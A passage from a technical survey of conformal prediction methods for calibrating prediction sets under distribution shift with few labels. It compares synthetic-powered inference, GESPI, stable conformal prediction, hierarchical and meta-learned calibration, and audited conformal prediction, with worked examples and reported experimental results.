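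Choosing the 20 source classes whose scores looked most like the target's helped in some of the difficult cases. It raised coverage from 84.3% to 89.1% for Siberian huskies, but only from 80.5% to 83.7% for jays.

The benefit was clearer at the 98% target. Fifteen labeled examples are too few for a finite threshold at that level, so the target-only prediction sets contained all 30 classes, while SPI's sets contained 6.6 on average. However, SPI guarantees only 93.75% coverage, the same as using the largest target score as the threshold. The source data usually raised coverage above that figure, but the extra coverage is not guaranteed.

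Generated images were a harder test of the guardrail. At a 90% target, a threshold calibrated on generated images of huskies covered only 44% of real husky photographs. SPI covered 80%, again about what the guardrail allows.

### SPI with an earlier survey

A second SPI experiment resembles a common situation in which last year's data are plentiful and this year's are scarce. Bashari and colleagues trained a model on one panel of a large US health survey to predict medical spending, then used the next panel as the source and the one after that as the target. Each age group had 1,000 source cases and 15 target cases, and the intended coverage was 90%.

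The two panels were very similar. The source threshold alone and SPI both gave coverage close to 90%. Calibrating on only the 15 target labels was also valid, but its coverage varied much more between samples and its intervals were wider. At the 95% and 98% levels, the target-only intervals were infinite.

Relying entirely on the old panel would have worked well here, but with no guarantee. SPI added protection and still gave similar results, so the protection did little to worsen performance when the source was good.

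### General Synthetic-Powered Inference

SPI changes the internal steps of conformal prediction, so it doesn't extend easily to other procedures. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, describe a simpler construction, GESPI, that runs an existing method three times and combines the results:

- the target-only set at miss rate α
- the pooled set, from source and target data together, at miss rate α
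- a looser target-only set, at miss rate α + ε.

An answer enters the final set if it is in the ordinary target-only set and also in at least one of the other two. In symbols,

GESPI set = target-only set(α) ∩ [ pooled set(α) ∪ target-only set(α + ε) ].

For split conformal prediction with one score, an intersection takes the smaller threshold and a union takes the larger one. The GESPI threshold is therefore

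min{ q(α), max{ q_pooled, q(α + ε) } }.

Suppose the user has 15 labels and chooses α = 0.05 and ε = 0.15. The ordinary rank is ⌈16 × 0.95⌉ = 16, but there are only 15 scores, so q(α) is infinite and the target-only set contains every answer. At the looser level, α + ε = 0.20, the rank is ⌈16 × 0.80⌉ = 13. GESPI therefore uses the larger of the pooled threshold and the 13th smallest target score. Average coverage is at least 13/16, or 81.25%.

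With the running example's 15 labels and 1,000 source scores, the pooled threshold is about 0.95 and covers 79% of target cases. The 13th target score is above this threshold in more than half of samples, which raises average coverage to about 84%, still far below the 95% goal.

Both methods restrict a threshold computed with source data to a range set by target labels. GESPI's range runs from the looser target-only threshold to the ordinary one, so its sets are never larger than the ordinary sets, and its coverage is at least 1 − α − ε. The pooled threshold is computed from both source and target scores. Bashari and colleagues found that GESPI and SPI perform similarly when the source is much larger than the target sample, and that GESPI does better when the source is smaller.

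The cap at the ordinary threshold has a drawback. When an unlucky sample makes the ordinary threshold too low, GESPI can't raise it. With 20 labels, a 90% target and a perfectly matching source, the chance of coverage below 80% is still 7%, the same as without the source, whereas SPI reduces it to 1%. A simpler version of GESPI leaves out the intersection and so can raise the threshold, but a poor source can then make the sets very large. Its miss rate is at most

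α + min{ε, d},

where d is the difference between the pooled set's actual miss rate and the one it would have with a matching source.

Bashari and colleagues describe ε as an "admission cost", the extra risk a user accepts for the chance to benefit from the source. They suggest setting it to a fraction of α, such as 0.2α or 0.5α. With few labels, such an ε may have no effect. For 20 labels and α = 0.10, setting ε = 0.02 gives a rank of 19 at both α and α + ε, so the source can't move the threshold. Setting ε = 0.05 gives a rank of 19 at α and 18 at α + ε. The user should compute both ranks before choosing ε.

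### GESPI on images and protein structures

The GESPI image experiment used the same 30 ImageNet classes, with 15 real photographs and 1,000 generated images per class, a 95% coverage target and ε = 0.02. The target-only prediction sets again contained all 30 classes. GESPI gave much smaller sets, with coverage near 95% and little variation when the generated images were good.

The looser target-only set, which supplies the guardrail, was far less dependable on its own. Its coverage for magpies averaged above 93% but fell as low as 60% in some samples. GESPI did better because the generated magpies were useful. If they had been misleadingly easy, GESPI would have used the same unreliable threshold as the target-only set. The generated huskies looked convincing, yet a threshold based on them covered only about 60% of real huskies, so a visual check is a poor test of source quality.

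SPI's set sizes are a good guide to the other method's, since the two performed about equally at these settings. With the same kind of generated images, Bashari and colleagues reported 4.0 labels per set for magpies at 95.8% coverage and 5.2 for huskies at 94.1%.

Another experiment applied GESPI to protein structures predicted by AlphaFold2. The aim was to withhold unreliable parts of each prediction so that, on average, at most a fraction α of a protein's residues (amino-acid units) were shown with an error above 3 ångströms. This is conformal risk control, which is similar to conformal prediction but limits an average loss instead of a miss rate. The target sample had ten proteins with known structures, and the source had up to 1,000 related sequences.

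For one protein, with α = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the target-only method withheld every residue. GESPI withheld 85.6% and showed about 7% of the residues with large errors, which is above α but below the 10% guardrail. Over ten random splits of the proteins, GESPI's error rate averaged close to α and varied less than the looser target-only method's.

Two details make this experiment less conclusive. The related sequences had no measured structures, so the experiment used AlphaFold2's own error estimates instead of the true errors. The guarantee also depends on an extra assumption, plausible for AlphaFold2, that no more than half of a protein's residues could have large errors.

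### Stable Conformal Prediction

SPI and GESPI do not use the inputs after computing the scores. *Stable Localized Conformal Prediction via Transduction* (Min, Peng and Zou, 2026) presents Stable Conformal Prediction (StCP), which also uses unlabeled target inputs. StCP is meant to make the size of the prediction sets depend less on which target cases the user happened to label.

1. Use the labeled source data to learn how the distribution of scores depends on the input.
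2. Average this distribution over the unlabeled target inputs, to estimate the overall distribution of target scores.
3. Adjust the learned model so that the estimate agrees better with the scores of the few labeled target cases, with a penalty for moving away from the source model.
4. Read the threshold from the adjusted estimate.

Suppose, for example, that source scores are uniform between 0 and 0.5 on easy cases and between 0 and 1 on hard ones. If 80% of source cases are easy, the source threshold for 90% coverage is 0.5. If unlabeled inputs show that 80% of target cases are hard, the second step raises the threshold to 0.875.

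The threshold of 0.875 would be correct if hard cases had the same scores in both domains. If hard target cases instead have scores between 0 and 1.2, this threshold covers only 78% of target cases, and 90% coverage requires a threshold of 1.05. The target labels provide evidence of this change, which the third step uses to raise the threshold.

The parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty in the third step. At λ = 0, the method returns the ordinary threshold computed from the target labels. As λ grows, the threshold approaches the source-based estimate, which is 0.875 in the example. A large λ makes the prediction sets more stable and the method more dependent on the source model.

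Min and colleagues prove that the variance of the average set size is of order 1/n for the ordinary method and, under favorable conditions, of order

1/M + 1/(n(1 + λ)²)

for StCP, where M is the number of unlabeled target inputs. The price is a weaker coverage guarantee. For a fixed λ, they show that coverage is close to the target if either λ is small and the model can fit the target scores, or λ is large and the source-based threshold is accurate. The bound contains an unspecified constant and assumes that the true score distribution belongs to the chosen family of models, so a user can't turn it into a percentage.

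### Choosing λ with a tolerance

When the quality of the source is uncertain, Min and colleagues recommend choosing λ from the data. The user sets a tolerance, such as 2 percentage points, computes the target scores' quantiles at 88% and 92%, and picks the largest λ whose threshold lies between them. This again confines the threshold to a range of target scores, and the resulting guarantee needs only exchangeability.

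With 30 labels, the quantile formulas give a range from the 27th to the 28th smallest score. Average coverage at the 27th is 27/31, or 87.1%, slightly below the theorem's 88% because the formulas omit the usual n + 1 correction.

The experiments used five real datasets, each divided so that the source and target parts differed. Each experiment used 30 target labels and 500 or 1,000 unlabeled target inputs, and was repeated 50 times. The results below are for the Tennessee school-achievement data, with a score that adapts the interval width to each input.

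| | Coverage | Average interval width | Standard deviation of the average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels only | 89.9% | 39.8 | 8.8 |
| StCP, λ chosen from the data | 91.8% | 41.4 | 5.7 |
| True labels for the 1,000 unlabeled cases as well | 90.2% | 37.6 | 1.5 |

StCP reduced the variation in interval width by about a third but made the intervals slightly wider on average. Labeling the 1,000 extra cases would have helped far more. The higher coverage is puzzling because the ordinary threshold for 30 labels is the 28th score and, under the formulas, StCP's threshold can't exceed it. The experiments may have used a wider range than those formulas give.

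Using the source-based estimate without correction worked much less well. On microscope images of kidney tissue, it covered 99.8% of cases with 7.6 labels per set. Using only the labeled target data covered 90.9% with 4.3 labels per set, and StCP covered 92.3% with 4.5.

In a simulation, adding source data with the data-driven λ reduced the standard deviation of the average interval width from 1.12 to 0.88 with 30 target labels, from 0.50 to 0.38 with 100, and from 0.25 to 0.16 with 500. The absolute reduction was largest with the fewest labels. Min and colleagues also report 0.77 for 30 labels, but this uses the best λ in hindsight, which a user would not know.

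### Comparing the methods

The table assumes 20 target labels, 1,000 source labels and 90% target coverage. The settings are β = 0.4 for SPI, ε = 0.05 for GESPI and a tolerance of 2 points for StCP. All the worst cases assume that the target labels are a random sample of the cases the predictor will serve.

| Method | When coverage is close to 90% | Allowed range of the threshold | Worst-case average coverage | Benefit from a good source |
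|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels only | Always, on average | 19th target score | 90.5% | None |
| Plain pooling | Source and target scores have nearly the same distribution | No limits | No guarantee | A much steadier threshold |
| SPI | Source and target thresholds are close | 18th to 20th target score | 85.7% | About half the spread in coverage, and fewer very low thresholds |
| GESPI | Pooled and target thresholds are close | 18th to 19th target score | 85.7% | Smaller sets, never larger than the target-only sets |
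| StCP | Scores depend on the inputs in a similar way in both domains | 18th to 19th target score | 85.7% | Set sizes that vary less between samples |

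## Learning the calibration from related tasks

SPI, GESPI and StCP all use data from a single source domain, but some users have data from many. Suppose a company has installed the same tumor classifier at 40 hospitals, with labeled cases from each, before a 41st hospital joins. The company can use the earlier data to estimate how much the right threshold varies between hospitals, which it couldn't do with data from only one. Meta-learning uses such collections to train a model on many prediction problems, called tasks, so that the model can handle a new one after a few examples. Here each hospital is a task, with its own distribution of scans and diagnoses.

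Most of these methods assume that the tasks are exchangeable, meaning that the 41st hospital was equally likely to have been the first. This holds if the hospitals are a random sample from a large population and the cases are a random sample within each hospital.

### Covering a new group without any labels from it

*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) studies this kind of two-stage draw. Its simplest method picks one labeled case at random from each earlier group and applies the ordinary conformal formula to those cases. They are exchangeable with a case from a new group, so the marginal guarantee holds. A 90% target requires at least nine earlier groups, however many cases each group contains.

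This method discards most of the labels. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keep them all in a method called hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP). With K calibration groups, each group gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), shared equally among its cases. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite score that stands for the new group. The threshold is the smallest t for which

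(1/(K + 1)) Σ Fₖ(t) ≥ 1 − α,

where Fₖ(t) is the share of group k's scores that are at most t. Coverage for a case from a new group is at least 1 − α and, if scores from different groups never tie, at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1).

In a simulation with 50 calibration groups of five cases and an 80% target, HCP covered 81.3% on average and the one-case-per-group method covered 80.5%, with intervals of nearly equal width. Judging from the standard errors Lee and colleagues report, coverage varied between repetitions with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for HCP and 6 for the one-case-per-group method. The extra cases make the threshold steadier, but they don't reduce the number of groups required.

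The infinite score matters when there are few groups. Dunn and colleagues also average the groups' distribution functions without it, but this method's coverage is guaranteed only as the number of groups grows. With ten calibration groups, it covered 76.6% in the simulation, against the 80% target. Another of their methods repeatedly picks one case per group and averages the results. They proved only 1 − 2α coverage for it, but Lee and colleagues raised this to 1 − α by showing that the method is equivalent to HCP on resampled data.

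Dunn and colleagues tested their methods on the reaction times of 18 commercial drivers, measured over nine days of restricted sleep. They held out each driver in turn and calibrated on the other 17. At a 90% target, the one-case-per-driver method covered 94% of the held-out measurements. This matches the expected coverage of 17/18, since the rank formula selects the largest of 17 scores. Adding two more drivers would have brought coverage closer to 90%, but measuring each driver on more days would not have.

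### What an average over tasks hides

These guarantees average over new groups as well as over cases. To extend the running example, suppose there are three equally common kinds of hospital, with scores uniform from 0 to 0.8, 0 to 1.0, and 0 to 1.2. With data from many hospitals, HCP would set a threshold of about 0.927. Coverage then averages 90%, but it is 100% at the easiest hospitals and 77% at the hardest.

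The 41st hospital cannot tell from the guarantee which kind it is. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) shows that coverage conditional on the environment (the group or site) cannot be guaranteed in general, although approximate versions can hold. It also finds that using limited information from the new environment can shrink prediction sets, including those from HCP.

### Predicting the threshold from a few examples

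In *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021) use a few labels from the new task to predict its threshold. They divide the earlier tasks into training tasks and calibration tasks.

1. On the training tasks, learn a nonconformity score that adapts to a new task from k labeled examples. For images, they use a prototypical network, which converts each image into a list of numbers and averages the examples of each class into a "prototype". The score of a candidate class is the distance from the new image to that class's prototype.
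2. On the training tasks, also teach a second network to predict the threshold. Its inputs are the scores of the k examples, each computed with that example left out of the prototypes. The correct output is the 1 − α quantile of the task's scores, estimated from many more labeled cases.
3. On the l calibration tasks, compute each predicted threshold Qᵢ and find a single correction Λ, the smallest λ for which (1/(l + 1)) Σ Fᵢ(Qᵢ + λ) ≥ 1 − α. As before, Fᵢ is the distribution function of the scores in task i.
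4. On the new task, predict Q from its k examples and use Q + Λ as the threshold.

The third step guarantees that a case from a new task scores at most Q + Λ with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the second network is. The proof assumes each Fᵢ is known. In practice the user estimates it from labels, and the probability is then also an average over those labels.

The correction Λ is the HCP threshold computed after subtracting each task's predicted threshold from its scores. It therefore needs the same minimum number of calibration tasks as HCP, nine for 90% coverage and 19 for 95%. The same k examples can both adapt the score and predict the threshold, because the proof relies on exchangeable tasks and not on ranks among those examples.

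In the three-hospital example, the correct thresholds are 0.72, 0.90 and 1.08. Suppose the network predicts 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, which are all too low and too close together. With many calibration tasks, the correction is 0.089.

| Range of scores | Coverage with one threshold for all | Predicted threshold | Corrected threshold | Coverage after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.8 | 100% | 0.70 | 0.789 | 98.6% |
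| 0 to 1.0 | 92.7% | 0.80 | 0.889 | 88.9% |
| 0 to 1.2 | 77.3% | 0.90 | 0.989 | 82.4% |

Both approaches average 90% coverage. The predictions raise coverage at the hardest hospitals from 77% to 82%, but a single correction can't spread out predictions that are too close together. Fisch and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the target in every task as k grows, if the network's predictions converge to the true quantiles. With a small, fixed k, coverage in a particular task can still fall well short of the target.

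### Results on images, text and molecules

Fisch and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of task. In the image tasks, the model had to tell apart ten classes absent from its training, taken from miniImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. In the text tasks, taken from the FewRel dataset, it had to tell apart ten new types of relation between two entities named in a sentence. The model received 16 examples per class in both. In the chemistry tasks, it received 16 molecules and had to predict the activity of others in the same laboratory assay. The 296 assays came from ChEMBL, with 208 for training, 44 for validation and 44 for testing.

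The baseline was full conformal prediction using only the new task's examples. It used the same kind of meta-learned score, so the comparison mainly tests the threshold.

| Task | Target coverage | Baseline: coverage, set size | Meta-learned: coverage, set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 95% | 100%, 10.00 labels | 95%, 3.80 labels |
| Images | 90% | 94%, 4.22 labels | 90%, 2.85 labels |
| Text | 95% | 100%, 10.00 labels | 95%, 1.65 labels |
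| Text | 90% | 94%, 1.84 labels | 90%, 1.39 labels |
| Chemistry | 95% | 100%, infinite width | 97%, width 3.44 |
| Chemistry | 90% | 94%, width 3.28 | 92%, width 2.62 |
| Chemistry | 80% | 82%, width 2.08 | 82%, width 1.95 |

At 95% coverage, the baseline returned all ten labels because it calibrated each class separately with 16 scores, and a finite threshold requires at least 19. The chemistry baseline had 16 scores in total, so its intervals were infinite. The meta-learned threshold avoids this limit because its guarantee depends on the number of calibration tasks.

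The gain is smaller when the baseline's coverage is close to the target. At 90%, the baseline has to use the largest of 16 scores, which covers 16/17 (94%) of cases, so rounding accounts for part of its extra size. In chemistry at the 80% target, both methods covered 82%, and the meta-learned intervals were only 6% narrower. The chemistry intervals were also still wide in practice. One unit on the activity scale is a tenfold difference in concentration, so a width of 2.62 spans a factor of about 400.

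The formula for Λ probably explains why the chemistry coverage exceeded its target. If the other 43 test assays supplied the correction, their average coverage had to reach 0.95 × 44/43, or 97.2%, which is close to the measured 97%.

Fisch and colleagues also give a PAC version, which allows for error in estimating the calibration tasks' score distributions from limited data. At 95% coverage and 90% confidence, it enlarged the image sets from 3.80 to 3.98 labels and widened the chemistry intervals from 3.44 to 5.25. The increase was larger in chemistry because it had fewer tasks and fewer cases per task. The coverage guarantee is still an average over new tasks, so it doesn't apply to each task individually.

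### A guarantee for most new tasks

A hospital that relies on its own coverage figure needs a guarantee that holds for most hospitals individually. Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *PAC Prediction Sets for Meta-Learning*, provide one with a method called Meta-PS. It has three error levels:

- α is the miss rate that the user tolerates within the new task.
- γ is the tolerated chance that the miss rate exceeds α, because the new task is unusual or the examples used to adapt the model to it are unlucky.
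- δ is the tolerated chance that the earlier tasks were a misleading sample, so that failures are more common than γ.

The paper writes ε for the miss rate, which is α here, and α for what is γ here. With α = γ = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, the company can be 95% confident that at least 90% of new hospitals, each with its own adaptation examples, will have coverage of at least 90%.

Meta-PS applies the single-task PAC rule twice.

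1. In each of N calibration tasks, adapt the score with a few examples, then use other labels to set a PAC threshold with miss rate α and failure probability γ/2.
2. Treat the N thresholds as if they were scores, and apply the PAC rule to them with miss rate γ/2 and failure probability δ.
3. In the new task, adapt the score with the same number of examples and use the threshold from step 2 unchanged.

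The new task needs labels only to adapt the model, not to calibrate it. Suppose the new task had enough labels to compute its own PAC threshold. That threshold would reach the required coverage with probability at least 1 − γ/2. If the calibration tasks are a good sample, the threshold from step 2 is at least as high with probability at least 1 − γ/2. Both therefore hold with probability at least 1 − γ, and because raising the threshold cannot reduce coverage, the threshold from step 2 then also reaches the required coverage.

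The method requires many earlier tasks. The most cautious finite choice in step 2 is the largest of the N thresholds, which satisfies the PAC rule only if

(1 − γ/2)ᴺ ≤ δ.

For γ = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, this requires 59 tasks, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Each calibration task must also have enough labels for its own PAC threshold. The table gives both minimums for 90% coverage.

| γ | δ | Calibration tasks | Calibration labels per task |
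|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 22 | 22 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 29 | 22 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 45 | 29 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 59 | 29 |
| 0.10 | 10⁻⁵ | 225 | 29 |

With 40 hospitals, the company could guarantee coverage at 80% of new hospitals but not at 90%, at either 90% or 95% confidence. With the minimum number of tasks, one difficult hospital sets the threshold for every new one, so the prediction sets at easier hospitals may be much larger than necessary. The two-stage construction also makes the sets more conservative. Dunn and colleagues had proposed a similar method for marginal coverage, which computes a threshold for each group and then another across groups. In the simulation with 50 calibration groups, its coverage was 96%, against a target of 80%.

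### How Meta-PS performed

Park and colleagues set α = γ = 0.10 and δ = 10⁻⁵ in their three main experiments. The miniImageNet and FewRel tasks each had five classes, with 25 labels for adaptation. Both experiments used 500 calibration tasks with 2,500 labels each, for which the PAC rule picks the 494th smallest threshold.

The third experiment used a US telephone health survey run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to predict whether a person had ever had a heart attack. Each task was one state in one year, with ten labels for adaptation. There were 250 calibration tasks with 3,000 labels each, so the rule had to use the largest threshold.

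In all three experiments, Meta-PS kept the miss rate below 10% in at least 90% of trials, which varied the new task and its adaptation examples. Pooling all the calibration labels to set one PAC threshold did not achieve this. Neither did the PAC version of Fisch and colleagues' method, as one might expect, since it averages over new tasks.

Park and colleagues also compared Meta-PS with a PAC threshold computed from target labels alone. They describe this baseline as too conservative, but on miniImageNet it had too few labels to be anything else. With n labels, a finite threshold requires 0.9ⁿ ≤ 10⁻⁵, which means at least 110 labels. The baseline had only 100 (20 from each of five classes), so it had to return all five classes every time.

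The baseline also has to meet a stricter requirement in this comparison. In Meta-PS, δ covers only the draw of calibration tasks and their data, while γ, which is 0.10, covers an unlucky draw of target examples. The baseline has to guard against an unlucky draw of target labels at δ = 10⁻⁵. At an ordinary 90% confidence, 100 target labels would be more than enough to give the baseline a finite threshold.

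Another experiment used distorted CIFAR-10 photographs with an 80% coverage target, and gave the baseline 200 calibration labels, enough for a finite threshold. The baseline did only slightly worse than Meta-PS, whose practical advantage was that it needed 50 labels from the new task instead of 250.

The heart data also show that a 90% guarantee can mean little when one answer is much more common. About 6% of respondents had had a heart attack, so always answering "no heart attack" would be right about 94% of the time. The model also gives zero probability to any class missing from its ten adaptation examples. If those examples are a random sample, they include no heart attack about 54% of the time.

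### Borrowing for smaller sets and calibrating on the target

Related tasks can also improve the score when the coverage guarantee doesn't depend on them. Dunn and colleagues use them this way for a group that already has some data. They shift the estimate of the group's mean toward the means of other groups, then calibrate on the group's own observations, so coverage holds even if the other groups are irrelevant. In simulations with 20 observations per group, this gave smaller prediction sets when the noise within groups was large.

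*Few-Shot Calibration of Set Predictors via Meta-Learned Cross-Validation-Based Conformal Prediction* (Sangwoo Park, Cohen and Simeone, 2022) applies the same principle to neural networks. Its method, meta-XB, uses earlier tasks to learn a network's starting weights, adjusting them by gradient descent to minimize the average size of the prediction sets. Set size changes in jumps, so meta-XB uses smooth approximations. (Sangdon Park, first author of the Meta-PS paper, is a different person.)

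With nine examples from the new task and a 90% target, meta-XB then works as follows.

1. Train the network nine times from the learned starting weights, leaving out a different example each time.
2. Score each example with the network that did not train on it.
3. Score a candidate answer for a new input with all nine networks, and take the lowest of its scores.
4. Include the answer if that lowest score is no higher than the largest of the nine example scores.

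Every example helps both to train the networks and to calibrate them. With nine examples, the minimum for 90% coverage, setting even one aside for training alone would leave too few for a finite threshold under the split method. Training fewer networks, each with several examples left out, limits the guarantee in small samples. With 20 examples in five groups, the theorem applies only to miss rates above about 17%, so it can't guarantee 90% coverage.

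In a simulation with five classes and nine examples per task, meta-XB returned about three labels per set after training on 100 tasks, while the same cross-validation method without meta-learning returned more than four. The advantage lasted up to about 40 examples per task, but by 80 the conventional methods were preferable.

Park and colleagues also tested meta-XB on pairs of radio signal types, with nine examples and a 90% coverage target, and on pairs of miniImageNet classes, with four examples and an 80% target. On the radio signals, meta-XB gave smaller prediction sets than the conventional ones, which generally contained both answers. In both experiments, meta-XB met the coverage target in each task, but a version of Fisch and colleagues' method missed it in some.

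This guarantee holds within each task and doesn't require the tasks to be exchangeable. If the 41st hospital is unlike the other 40, the sets may be large, but marginal coverage still holds. However, coverage with one particular draw of nine examples can be much lower.

### Is a new hospital a random draw?

Coverage for HCP, Meta-PS, and Fisch and colleagues' method depends on the tasks being exchangeable. The benchmarks test this only weakly, because researchers build many tasks from a few classes.

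In the Meta-PS experiment on miniImageNet, all 500 calibration tasks drew their five classes from the same 16. Each class appeared in about 156 tasks, and 89% of pairs of tasks had at least one class in common. At most three tasks can be chosen so that no two share a class. The 1.25 million calibration labels came from at most 9,600 distinct photographs. The 500 tasks are therefore much weaker evidence about unfamiliar classes than 500 separately collected datasets would be. The test tasks used 20 other classes, so the good coverage is evidence that the method works beyond the original 16. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it assumes that new tasks come from the same population as the calibration tasks.

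Another limitation is that, in each trial, Fisch and colleagues randomly divided a collection of tasks into calibration tasks and one target task. This makes the tasks exchangeable by design, as with random splits of a single labeled pool, so the coverage figures can't show whether a real new task would be exchangeable with the calibration tasks.

The heart data are closer to real use because the calibration tasks came from 2015 to 2019 and the test tasks from 2020. But each year has 53 tasks from largely the same states, so almost every test state had appeared before. If a state's threshold hardly changed from year to year, the 250 calibration tasks would carry only about as much information as 53 independent tasks. The largest of 53 independent thresholds gives 93% confidence at γ = 0.10, well below the nominal 99.999%.

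Park and colleagues defend the assumption for a system that gradually acquires new labels, because they think it is reasonable to model those labels as random draws from all possible labels. They add that the assumption need not hold exactly. Their argument is less convincing for hospitals or countries. Large teaching hospitals may adopt a classifier before small rural ones do, and a company may expand abroad only after it has covered its home market. The order of joining is then informative, and the later sites may be harder than almost all of the earlier ones.

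Unlabeled inputs allow a rough check of exchangeability. If 41 hospitals are exchangeable, the chance that the newest has the highest or lowest average model confidence is 2/41, or about 5%. An extreme result is therefore a warning sign, but any other result is only weak evidence that the new hospital is exchangeable with the rest.

Counting misses on labels from the new site is a more direct check. With 20 labels, five or more misses would cast doubt on 90% coverage, but a threshold with true coverage of 75% would produce that many only about 59% of the time.

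The site can also use those 20 labels to get the same guardrail as in SPI, by keeping the meta-learned threshold between the 18th and 20th smallest of its own scores. The guardrail works only if the site doesn't also use those labels to adapt the score.

### Recent extensions

Few papers from 2025 and 2026 directly continue this work on calibrating a new task from a few labels. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) is part of the research on grouped data. *Optimizing In-Context Learning for Efficient Full Conformal Prediction* (2025) is closer to meta-XB. In-context learning means giving a trained model a new task's examples as part of its input, without changing its weights. This reduces the computation needed for full conformal prediction by avoiding repeated retraining. The paper leaves regression and large real-world applications to future work.

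*Calibrating Wireless AI via Meta-Learned Context-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses related tasks to estimate density ratios, which are then used to reweight the calibration data. A model trained on many network conditions predicts the ratio between any two of them from their descriptions, so estimating the ratio for a new condition requires no data from that condition. Like other density-ratio weighting, this method corrects only for covariate shift.

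*Privacy-preserving Meta-analysis through Low-Rank Basis Hunting* (2026) treats whole studies as the exchangeable tasks in a meta-analysis and uses errors on earlier studies to set an interval for a new one. At a given input, the interval has the same width for every new study. The paper suggests giving more weight to similar studies so that the width adapts to the new study.

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) develops this kind of weighting for statistical inference with synthetic data. It weights each earlier task by its relevance, and its guarantee weakens by an explicit amount as the tasks depart from exchangeability. Barber and colleagues take the same approach with individual cases, and the departure is just as hard to measure here with few labels.

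## Dividing the labels between adapting the model and calibrating it

Meta-learned scores adapt to a new domain with a few labels, but learning them requires many earlier tasks. A user with a single source domain has to choose between using all the target labels to set a new threshold and using some of them to improve the model.

A new threshold restores average coverage, but a model that does poorly in the new domain still needs large prediction sets. The misses can also fall mostly on one kind of case. For example, if 10% of target scans come from an unfamiliar scanner and the model is confidently wrong on all of them, a threshold can miss all of them and still reach 90% coverage. Retraining could help with both problems, but it uses labels that calibration needs.

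### Why the same labels cannot simply do both jobs

Training cases tend to score too low to set a threshold. Suppose a company uses a regression model to predict wear on ten new types of machine, and the model has a different bias for each type. For each type, the company labels m cases and subtracts the model's average error on them from later predictions. If the correction were perfect, the remaining errors would be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

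The average error includes the noise of each labeled case, so subtracting it from a labeled case's error removes part of that case's own noise and leaves a variance of 1 − 1/m. A new case's error has variance 1 + 1/m, because it includes both the case's own noise and the noise in the correction. The table shows what happens if the company sets its threshold at the 90th percentile of the labeled cases' remaining errors. It leaves out sampling variation in that percentile.

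| Labels per type | Standard deviation of error, labeled cases | Standard deviation of error, new cases | Coverage of new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 1.10 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 86% |

The rank proof fails here because the labeled cases influenced the correction and the test case did not, so their scores are not exchangeable. The bias is worse for flexible models. A large neural network can fit 100 labels exactly, as in the table's first row.

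*Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem on medical images. Adapting the models with a few labels per class raised accuracy by an average of 16.9 percentage points. Calibrating on those same labels gave smaller prediction sets, but coverage fell below the target.

The simplest remedy is to divide the labels at random, adapt the model on one part and calibrate it on the other. Because the adapted model is fixed before calibration, the usual guarantees hold.

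### Audited Conformal Prediction

With few labels, learning when the old model is wrong may be easier than learning the right answers. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this idea.

1. Divide the target labels at random into two halves.
2. For each case in one half, record whether the old model's top answer is correct. Train a small "audit model" to predict this from the input and from signals such as the old model's confidence.
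3. Use the audit model's output r(x), the estimated probability that the top answer is correct, to adjust either the old model's probabilities or the way the thresholds are set.
4. Calibrate on the other half.

In a two-class problem, the method adjusts the probabilities by giving r(x) to the old model's top answer and the rest to the other class. Suppose the old model gives "tumor" a probability of 0.97, but the audit model estimates a 60% chance that this answer is correct. The adjusted probabilities are 0.6 for tumor and 0.4 for normal tissue. If the estimate were 10%, normal tissue would get 0.9, so the audit model can reverse the old model's answer. With more than two classes, the method by default divides the remainder according to which classes were correct when the old model wrongly gave the same answer. Marginal coverage holds no matter how poor the audit model is.

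The alternative keeps the old model's scores but calibrates by predicted reliability, r(x). A simple version sets one threshold for cases with r(x) up to 0.7 and another for the rest. A more complex version uses five cutoffs, from 0.5 to 0.9, and aims for 90% coverage above and below each one. This requires solving an optimization problem for every candidate answer.

This version guarantees coverage for the groups that the audit model defines. For the groups that a perfect audit model would define, Zhou and colleagues prove coverage of at least

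1 − α − (1 + α)d/p,

where p is the group's share of all cases and d is the share of all cases that the audit model puts on the wrong side of the cutoff. If the unreliable group makes up 20% of cases and the audit model misplaces 4%, a 90% target guarantees only 68% coverage in that group.

### How well auditing covers the hard cases

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with five classes and a 90% target. They trained the old model on 10,000 cases, then made the labels random for 10% of the target population. They called a case hard if the old model had at most a 50% chance of being right. Judging from the reported averages, about 18% of cases were hard, presumably because the old model also made mistakes on some unshifted cases.

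Each cell gives coverage of the hard cases, followed by the average number of labels per set over all cases. The label counts include both halves.

| Method | 200 labels | 1,000 labels | 5,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold only | 45%, 1.24 | 45%, 1.19 | 46%, 1.21 |
| Retrained model | 81%, 3.78 | 68%, 2.42 | 73%, 1.74 |
| Audit, adjusted probabilities | 67%, 1.91 | 84%, 1.76 | 87%, 1.71 |
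| Audit, one cutoff | 56%, 1.54 | 85%, 1.80 | 91%, 1.83 |
| Audit, five cutoffs | 74%, 2.22 | 90%, 1.94 | 91%, 1.85 |

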